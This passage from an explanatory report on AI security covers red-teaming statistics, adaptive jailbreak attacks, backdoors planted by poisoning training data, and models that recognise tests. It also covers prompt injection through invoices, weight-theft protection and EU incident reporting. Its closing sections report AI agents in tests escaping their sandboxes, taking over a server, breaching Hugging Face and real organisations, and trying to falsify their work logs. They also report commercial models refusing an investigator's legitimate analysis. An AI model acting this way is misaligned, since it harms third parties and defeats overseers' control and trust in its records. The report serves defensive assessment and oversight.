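Even after 300 failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as about 1 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Version 2.1 had 200 clean nights, so its failure rate could be up to 1.5 percent, and the tester would need about 3,000 clean nights to lower the limit to 0.1 percent. Version 2.4 is clearly worse, because it failed on 31 of its 200 nights and its true failure rate is plausibly between about 11 and 21 percent.

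A success rate of 1 percent may be all an attacker needs. The probability of at least one success in 100 independent tries is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The contractor with 100 reports could thus have a 63 percent chance of misleading an assistant that had passed all 300 trials.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
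| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The attempts in a real test are rarely independent. If 300 attempts are slight variations on ten ideas, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and after ten trials without a successful attack, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. For agents that use software tools, Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4.68 to 4.96 percent. The interval is so narrow that it seems to have been calculated as if each attempt were independent. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since a small group of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Statistical models can account for some of these effects. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at NIST use models that estimate the difficulty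 of each test question and separate the different sources of variation in the results.

### Attackers who learn from failure

The 1 percent and 63 percent figures both assume that every try has the same chance of success. A determined attacker could exceed them by learning from failed tries. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested two attacking models at OpenAI with the same number of queries. The model that could build on its earlier attempts succeeded more often than the one that started afresh each time, especially when the number of queries was large.

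In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), Yin, Jin and colleagues used a small open-weight model to write attacks on GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model. Trained with two existing methods, the small model made ten attempts at each of 560 test cases and never succeeded. By the arithmetic above, 5,600 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05 percent. The researchers then trained the same small model in stages, against targets of increasing difficulty, and tested it on Terra and a sister model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Neither target model had been changed, but 18.3 percent of single attempts on Terra now succeeded, and the small model broke 45 percent of the test cases within ten attempts. Against Luna, it broke 93.8 percent.

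The results also show why average success rates are hard to interpret. If every attempt on Terra had an independent 18.3 percent chance of success, ten attempts would break about 87 percent of the cases, not the 45 percent observed. Some cases must therefore be easy to break, while others withstand almost every attempt. A calculation that assumes independent attempts can thus overestimate an attacker's success as well as underestimate it.

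Two months earlier, OpenAI had published much better results for GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues found that the model resisted every replayed human attack from the competition on hidden instructions, and that new attacks by GPT-Red, a model trained to find such weaknesses, succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. The scenarios and model versions differed from those of Yin and colleagues, so the figures do not contradict each other. But anyone who treated "less than 4 percent" as a fixed property of GPT-5.6 would have been badly misled. According to *AutoPI* (2026), robustness depends on the worst case, so a test that omits one technique can overstate robustness even if the testers adapt well within the techniques they use.

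### How little poisoned data is enough

A backdoor is harder to find than a weakness to prompt injection, because only the attacker knows the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much poisoned text is needed to plant a backdoor. The researchers trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The backdoor was harmless and made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

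The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

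Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor, which made an AI agent run an attacker's command when an ordinary-looking file path appeared in its prompt. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the text used in the first stage of training, then turned the model into an agent using only clean data, as a careful developer would. In their largest model, with 4 billion weights, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of the prompts containing the trigger. Without the trigger, the harmful command appeared in at most 0.06 percent of samples, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

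Attacks that are useful to an attacker seem to need more poisoned data than attacks that only make a model produce gibberish. With a different trigger, when Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents from about 500,000 to 2,500, the share of prompts on which the backdoor worked fell from 20 to 1.4 percent. They trained only one model at each level, and all the models in both studies were much smaller than frontier models. But the success rate rose with model size in the agent study, so there is little reason to expect size alone to protect larger models.

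Ordinary testing cannot rule out a backdoor like this, but the tester can find out where the training data came from and check what happens if the model misbehaves. Hu and colleagues consider screening an agent's actions before they run more practical than relying on perfectly clean data. The pressure limiter at the waterworks follows the same principle.

### What a passed test supports, and for how long

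A careful conclusion about the water company's assistant might read: "Version 1.3, with the recorded instructions and filters, produced no harmful schedule in 300 attempts over two weeks by four specialists who knew its defences." A supervisor can infer from this that a casual attacker would probably fail and that the provider has fixed the obvious weaknesses, but not that the assistant is secure or that version 1.4 would have passed.

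An update can make an AI system more or less resistant to errors and attacks. Of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In the invented pump example, the model got worse when the supplier retrained it. Tests for ordinary faults are easy to automate, so a provider can repeat them for every version. The provider should also run a fresh round of attacks after any significant change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its filters.

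Replaying old attacks is a useful first check, but developers can train a model to resist those specific attacks. OpenAI tried to avoid this with GPT-5.6 by training it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, then testing it on the stronger half and on types of task left out of training. In these tests, the model resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of attacks.

A test result can also go out of date without any change to the system, as happened when Yin and colleagues found better attacks on Terra. A test report should therefore have an expiry date. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* likewise argues that the Act's requirements call for continuous monitoring, because one-time certification is not enough.

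### Models that recognise a test

Language models create a further problem because they can often tell a test from real use. If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, the result will be too optimistic. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of 746 interactions and asked which were tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

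The evidence on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of AI control of robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the runs in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent of the others. This does not prove that recognising the test made it more careful, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most artificial. In one run, the model identified the simulation in its reasoning but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

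In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of harmful requests to 35 open-weight models. On average, the models complied with 18 percent of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 percent when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 percent when it stated that the situation was real. Models are therefore not always safest when they appear to be under test.

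The uncertainty is still serious enough to affect decisions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real work and measuring how easily models identify them as tests. They should also report how often a model's reasoning mentions a test, although a model may recognise one without mentioning it there. The problem does not affect the pump controller, whose small predictive model receives only numbers and cannot recognise a test.

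### The case for testing all the same

Critics can fairly argue that passed tests create false confidence, particularly when a provider advertises a system as "secure" because none of 300 test attacks succeeded. Good tests are also expensive, and the provider might do more good by spending the money on simpler and safer designs.

A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. Nasr and colleagues point out that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust and can only fail to prove it broken, whereas one reproducible attack is enough to show that a weakness exists. The simulator tests proved that version 2.4 needed correction, but they could not prove version 2.1 safe. Without the retests, buyers might still believe that attacks on the 12 defences almost never succeed.

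Tests also help developers improve their systems. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's successful attacks, and it then resisted attacks better than earlier OpenAI models in all their evaluations. Competitions can help buyers choose between products. In the competition on hidden instructions, the models' ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. A buyer could therefore reasonably prefer a model with an attack success rate of 0.5 percent to one with 8.5 percent, although neither figure predicts how often real attacks will succeed.

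Testing and safer design also work well together. Since no number of failed attacks can rule out a successful one, testers should spend part of their budget examining what happens if an attack succeeds. At the water company, they would give the assistant the most harmful draft schedule they can devise and check whether the engineer notices it. If the engineer approves it, the limiter must still keep the pressure safe.

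## Checking the security around the model

An AI model that attackers can sometimes fool may still be part of a secure system, because the damage depends on what the system can read, change and send. Gardhouse and colleagues give an example. Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine and later tried the system at the Wall Street Journal, with a second AI agent acting as "CEO". Users could easily manipulate the vending agent, which lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The second agent did not prevent the losses, but they stayed small because the first agent only ran a vending machine. With access to the newspaper's payroll, the same model could have done far more damage.

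### An assistant that reads email and pays bills

Suppose the water company's accounts office buys a language-model assistant that reads email and pays suppliers. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text instructing the assistant to pay a new bank account and then forward the company's letters from its bank. If each such email has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and the fraudster sends 100, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent.

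In the first version, the installer logs the assistant in as the chief accountant. The assistant can then read every mailbox, add suppliers, email anyone and spend the whole €2 million in the company's account. One successful email can empty the account and expose years of confidential correspondence. The assistant can also delete the fraudulent invoice, so the company may first hear of the theft from its bank.

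The second version uses the same model with narrower permissions:

- **Read:** The assistant can open only the mailbox for invoices.
- **Change:** It can draft payments only to suppliers already on the company's list. Two employees handle any new supplier or account number, and they phone the supplier on a number already on file.
- **Send:** It can write only to the accounts team. It cannot open web links, because a link's address can carry stolen text out of the company.
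- **Pay:** The bank carries out up to €2,000 of its drafts a day. An employee must approve anything above that, after comparing the invoice with the original order.

The fraudster now gets nothing, because the assistant can pay only accounts on the list. A dishonest supplier on the list could still collect €2,000 a day without approval, or €10,000 between checks if the office reviews its accounts every five working days.

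| Design | Chance of a successful fraud | Most the fraudster can take | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad permissions | 63% | €2 million | €1.27 million |
| Broad permissions, but an employee approves every payment and catches 9 frauds in 10 | 10% | €2 million | €190,000 |
| Narrow permissions, fraud by a listed supplier using automatic payments | 63% | €10,000 | €6,300 |

The model is equally easy to fool in all three rows. Human approval alone helps a lot, but narrow permissions help more. Catching nine frauds in ten is optimistic for an employee who approves 200 payments a day. The approval screen should show the original invoice and the account number from the supplier list. It should not rely on the assistant's summary, because hidden text that changes a payment can change the summary too.

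The bank and the mail server have to enforce these limits, because hidden text can override a limit that exists only in the assistant's instructions. The NCSC's rule on privileges would forbid the automatic payments altogether, because the outsiders who write the invoices cannot make payments themselves. The company should therefore be able to justify its €2,000 exception, for example by the hours of work it saves.

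### Seven questions for an inspector

An inspector can apply the same reasoning to any AI system. The table lists the documents to request and a check to make on site, because the documents may describe a system that is no longer in use.

| Question | Evidence to request | Check on site |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy or alter the weights? | List of people and programs with access, and a log of every copy and change | Compute the live model's fingerprint and compare it with the approved one |
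| Where do the data and components come from? | Inventory of datasets, models and software, with versions and suppliers | Pick three entries and trace each to its source |
| What separates the test environment from the live one? | Network diagram, with separate accounts and keys for each | Try to reach a harmless live target from the test environment |
| What may an agent do? | Permission settings in the bank, mail server and other connected systems | Have the assistant attempt a forbidden payment of one euro |
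| What does the system log? | Records of inputs, model versions, actions and approvals, stored where the agent cannot edit them | Choose one payment and reconstruct it from the logs |
| How fast does the operator patch flaws? | Dates on which it learned of each serious flaw, tested the fix and installed it | Compare the installed versions with the suppliers' latest ones |
| How does the operator return to manual control? | Written procedure and the record of the last drill | Ask the night shift to switch over, and time it |

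The list that answers the first question must include suppliers' remote accounts and any program that installs updates automatically. In the invented pump case, a list of the waterworks' own staff would have missed the supplier's cloud connection. The third question should be answered with an actual test because AI agents got out of test environments in 2026.

A company that rents a language model over the internet doesn't have the model file, so an inspector can't compute the file's fingerprint there. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a possible solution. FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a sealed fingerprint. A checker can then verify the proof for a reply of about 1,000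 tokens (word fragments) in around 17 seconds.

The main obstacle is that producing a reply with its proof takes about 72 times as much computing as ordinary service. If an inspector instead demanded proof for only one reply in a thousand, chosen after the provider had answered, the provider's computing use would rise by about 7 percent. FlashProve is still a prototype, and Anthropic does not promise that the running code exactly matches the protocol it proved correct. Even a perfect version would only identify the model, which could still have given a harmful answer.

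### RAND's five levels of protection for model weights

For the pump controller, the main danger is that somebody alters the weights. For frontier models, theft is just as serious, and companies and officials often measure protection against it on a scale from the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These include exploiting old software, stealing passwords, bribing employees, compromising a supplier and breaking into a data centre with weapons. Some methods are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

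The experts also estimated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. Eight of the 38 routes were probably feasible only for states. RAND then defined five security levels, one for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular updates |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, compulsory outside security reviews |
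| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tight limits on access, software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, eight independent layers |

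An organisation has to cover every route an attacker could take, because a well-guarded server is of little use if a researcher keeps a second copy of the model's weights on a badly guarded one.

The hardware limit at level 4 relies on the large size of frontier models. If a model fills 2 terabytes and the hardware lets only 1 megabyte leave the storage each second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy the model, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

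RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5. Some believed the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed estimates that nobody could confirm through repeated trials like those testers run on models.

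The scale also covers only theft. It leaves out poisoned training data and most prompt injection, so a company could reach level 4 and still run an assistant that pays fraudulent invoices.

### How well the leading laboratories protect their weights

In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* set out 262 specific controls for reaching the third level, covering 31 of the more feasible attack routes. RAND designed them so that an organisation could introduce them step by step within 6 to 12 months.

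On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put even the two best-known laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that they are "not even fully" at level 3, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

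Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). This is a good objection to a precise rating, since an outsider can easily miss a control that a company has not disclosed. It does little to weaken the claim that state hackers could succeed, because Anthropic had conceded this in August. Its risk report described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that standard. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools, but ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports no security level from the company.

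There is therefore fairly strong evidence that neither company has reached level 4, but weaker evidence on whether they have fully reached level 3. No government appears to have published its own rating of a laboratory. The European Commission's AI Office could start by asking about insiders, because developers that sign the security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must include insider threats in their security goal. A developer that excludes the most sophisticated insiders should explain how it meets that commitment.

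A laboratory that protects its model's weights can still lose the methods it used to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal these methods, some of which are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation. A rival who learns the methods still has to pay for computers and training, so they are less immediately useful than a copy of the model. But their theft is much harder to prevent, because a company cannot confine what its researchers remember to a secure data centre.

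### Proofs for the software around the model

An AI system contains a lot of ordinary software, such as the program that opens an emailed image before the model processes it. A flaw there can let an attacker take over the computer without fooling the model. Testers search for such flaws by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. But even a 100-byte file can take about 10²⁴¹ forms, so fuzzing leaves almost all of them untried. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, although writing one used to take experts years.

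Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries (ready-made components that other programs use). Claude turned existing fuzz tests into exact mathematical statements and proved that the compiled code satisfies them. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning or read the proofs line by line.

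Claude also found faults, corrected them and proved the new versions correct. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions a fault in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary testing had missed such faults for years.

The guarantee is strong but narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it applies to 239 points at which the tests enter the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, the test program finishes without a crash or memory error. The proofs do not cover:

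- parts of a library that these tests never use
- larger inputs, or programs that run several threads at once
- chips other than RISC-V, a processor design much less common than x86
- mistakes in the mathematical description of the chip and the Linux operating system
- wrong results that do not cause a crash

Other researchers are working on the third gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have proved the behaviour of a complete Linux program on x86.

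The fourth gap is also a practical problem. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes tests of a compression program verified with Lean, another proof system. The verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs (quoted by jmason.ie, 2026), but the tester found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a memory error in the runtime, the support software that Lean programs need.

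The last gap is probably the most important for the accounts office. A payment program that sends money to the wrong account without crashing would satisfy this kind of proof. To rule that out, somebody first has to define correct behaviour, as the journalist Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen once people use the program.

In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Mythos 5 found more bugs when it was told the rules that the software should follow. The model was given old software with 21 known logic bugs, which are violations of such rules. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), when the model used one method, reasoning informally about whether the code is correct, it found 8 of the bugs if it had to infer the rules and all 21 if the researchers supplied them.

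The same research found a new flaw in Caliptra, a chip component that checks a device's built-in software. The flaw could have let the component run unchecked software. RAND expects devices with this kind of protection even at level 1, so a logic bug in one small component can undermine several levels.

None of these proofs covers how the AI model behaves. An image decoder proven free of memory errors will still pass an image of an altered stop sign to the model. An inspector should ask exactly what a proof establishes, then check that the product contains the compiled code that the proof covers.

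### Slower research, fewer outsiders and hurried patches

Rosen thinks the laboratories need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. All of this could slow research. In 2024, RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impossible. Software that lets researchers experiment on a model but not copy it can reduce the conflict between security and research, though it takes time to build and may not suit every experiment.

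Isolation can also shut out independent evaluators. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, supports giving them access to companies' internal systems, according to ProtoThema. Each evaluator's account is another that an attacker could steal, but evaluators could use the same restricted software as employees. A company that already lets hundreds of its own researchers use a model this way would have a weak security argument for refusing five outside evaluators.

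AI now finds software flaws faster than people can patch them. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, security researchers use its models to search for vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. After seven months, the public register contained 5,276 confirmed flaws, and software maintainers had publicly fixed 217 of them, or about 4 percent. Maintainers also have to deal with false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 reports from the project and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

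Installing every fix immediately would be dangerous too. Suppose the waterworks hurriedly installs an update to the program that collects its sensor readings, and the new version reports pressure in a different unit. The controller would act on wrong numbers, and the resulting outage would look much like an attack. The operator should first try the update on a copy of the system, then at one pumping station, and keep the old version ready to restore.

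If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, waiting may be worse than installing a faulty update. An operator that can run the pumps by hand can instead disconnect the vulnerable component while engineers test the fix. Inspectors should therefore consider the manual fallback when judging how quickly an operator patches. They should also expect faster action on a flaw reachable from the internet than on one in an isolated simulator.

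Removing unnecessary code avoids some of this rush. Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects, 11 of them designed for users who log in. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that all 11 let people who had not logged in reach code that should have been off limits to them. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, responded with a version that makes about 20 percent of its code unreachable without logging in. This protects against undiscovered flaws in that code, but not against an attacker who has stolen a valid password.

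### Is ordinary security practice enough?

Many security specialists think that AI systems mostly need the same protection as any other important computer system. Only 5 of the 38 ways to steal weights on RAND's list are specific to AI. RAND later found, in its work on laboratories' methods, that the measures at the lower levels closely match ordinary industry practice. Good practice would also have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw in autumn 2026. An agency that already inspects networks can therefore do much of this work without hiring AI researchers.

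The argument for special measures starts with the fact that neither figure measures how often attackers mislead an AI system that a company relies on. RAND counted ways to steal a model, and the NCSC described attacks that used AI against ordinary networks. Ordinary access control checks whether a user or program has permission to act. The accounts assistant has permission, so a payment it makes on a fraudster's instructions looks legitimate to the bank. Poisoned sensor readings also arrive through the proper channel. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act gives relatively little attention to the misuse of agents, while the Code of Practice for general-purpose models demands much more.

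Yet the best protection for the accounts assistant is the long-standing security practice of giving each program only the permissions it needs, which RAND includes in level 1. This practice has to be applied differently to a language model. A company can usually trust its chief accountant to ignore a strange instruction in an invoice, but it cannot trust a model doing the same job to ignore it. The model's permissions therefore have to depend on whose text it reads as well as on its task.

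Defences inside the model, such as training it to resist attacks, are a useful addition to the security around it but a poor substitute for that security. RAND's experts agreed that the effectiveness of many AI-specific measures was highly uncertain, and adaptive attacks have since defeated many published defences. Controls outside the model, such as a spending limit enforced by the bank, still work when someone invents a new attack on the model.

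An inspector with two days at the water company could reasonably spend the first on accounts, updates, backups and the manual drill. The second should go to the pump model's training records and the assistant's invoice mailbox, because an attack through either may involve no stolen password and leave nothing unusual in the access logs.

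## Responding when an AI system causes a security incident

A company whose AI system has caused harm has to limit the damage, save the evidence and tell the authorities, often on the same day. Four EU rules may require a report, and they differ in who must file it, who receives it and how soon it is due.

### Who reports what, and when

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline | Does it apply yet? |
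|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | In practice from December 2027 |
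| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Serious incidents and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" | Yes, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Companies in essential and important sectors, to the national response team or authority | Incidents that do or could severely disrupt a service or harm others | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | Yes, through national laws |
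| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer, to a national response team and ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report later | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |

The two AI Act duties are separate, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only Article 73. Article 73 will have little effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover reporting. If so, a pump controller of a type first sold in November 2027 could burst a water main in 2029, and no one would have to report it under Article 73.

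Article 55 does not set a reporting deadline in days, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose models does. Developers that sign the code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The code also gives them ten days to report a death and two to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

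The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty started 15 months before its main duties and covers products already on sale. The supplier of an old pump controller must therefore now report an exploited flaw.

### One burst main, several deadlines

Suppose that at 8:00 on Tuesday 9 May 2028, the Italian water company discovers that an intruder has used a flaw in the German supplier's update program to install an altered pump model. Pressure surged overnight, and a burst main seriously injured a cyclist. The company phones the supplier, which confirms the flaw at 10:00.

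| Deadline | Who reports | Under which law | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 10 May, 8:00 | Water company | NIS2, early warning | ACN |
| Wednesday 10 May, 10:00 | Supplier | Cyber Resilience Act, early warning | BSI and ENISA |
| Friday 12 May, 8:00 | Water company | NIS2, fuller notice | ACN |
| Friday 12 May, 10:00 | Supplier | Cyber Resilience Act, fuller notice | BSI and ENISA |
| Wednesday 24 May | Supplier | AI Act, serious injury | ACN |
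| Monday 12 June | Water company | NIS2, final report | ACN |

The supplier must also submit a final report on the flaw within 14 days of having a fix. It reports to the BSI because its head office is in Stuttgart, and the BSI should then pass the warning on to countries where the controller is sold. If the cyclist died, the AI Act deadline would be earlier, on 19 May. If the attack had caused serious and irreversible disruption of the water supply, the deadline would be 11 May, though a disruption that engineers fix by the evening probably doesn't qualify. Article 55 would not require a report to the AI Office, because the pump model is not a general-purpose model.

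If a corroded sensor had caused the same surge, no flaw would have been exploited and the Cyber Resilience Act would not require a report. The NIS2 and AI Act duties could still apply, since neither depends on there being an attacker.

The supplier's lawyer might try to use Article 73(9) of the AI Act to avoid reporting the incident under that Act. Under this article, providers of listed high-risk systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Cyber Resilience Act is probably not equivalent, because its reporting duties cover flaws in products rather than injuries to cyclists. Reporting under both laws is safer than risking a court ruling that the exemption didn't apply.

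Preserving evidence is the more urgent problem. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. But the water company wants clean software on its pumps within the hour. The engineers should switch to manual control, copy the altered model and the logs to separate storage, and record their cryptographic fingerprints before reinstalling the software.

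### The compromise of Hugging Face

The best-documented incident so far happened during a laboratory's own tests. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describing an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI had been testing the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on a set of hacking exercises with their safeguards reduced.

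A later technical report by OpenAI gives a fuller timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other messages on an internal server, and some reach the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm; staff on call trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the server, and take it offline |
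| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 and 20 July | New alarms lead OpenAI to the connection; it informs Hugging Face and stops the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the unreleased model |

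The agents were looking for the answers to their exercises. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing servers, obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The agents also used four accounts on four other services. On 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, agents again gained administrator access inside OpenAI's research network. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

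By 5 July OpenAI had enough information to stop the tests for longer than two days. It concedes in its report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages at the time. The Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a breach after they become aware of it. OpenAI met this deadline if the count starts on 20 July, because it told the Commission before it told the public. If the count starts on 5 July, the deadline was 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's live systems. It is unclear whether a developer's own agents taking over an internal server counts as a serious breach under the code.

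During its investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. The company instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what usually takes days. It advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need it. A national response team would be wise to follow this advice.

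### Repairs and revised accounts

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and changed its alarms so that serious ones reach someone within minutes, even at weekends. OpenAI removed the server that the agents had misused, blocked outgoing connections from its research environment and locked away the unreleased model's weights.

OpenAI also had to revise its first statement. In it, OpenAI (2026) called the stronger model "pre-release". A week later, the company said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and disclosed the four accounts on other services. OpenAI had also initially credited its security team with discovering the activity. That is true of the alarms on 19 July, but according to the technical report, the team saw no link to Hugging Face until the next day. Investigators should treat statements made in the first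 48 hours as provisional and ask for dated corrections.

Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work and took no payment from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. The investigators saw no successful change to the original records, but more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained false output that agents had planted, all of it easy to notice. OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, so nobody outside the company and its advisers has assessed the safeguards that failed.

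### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in the earliest case in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that ran the test environments.

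In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

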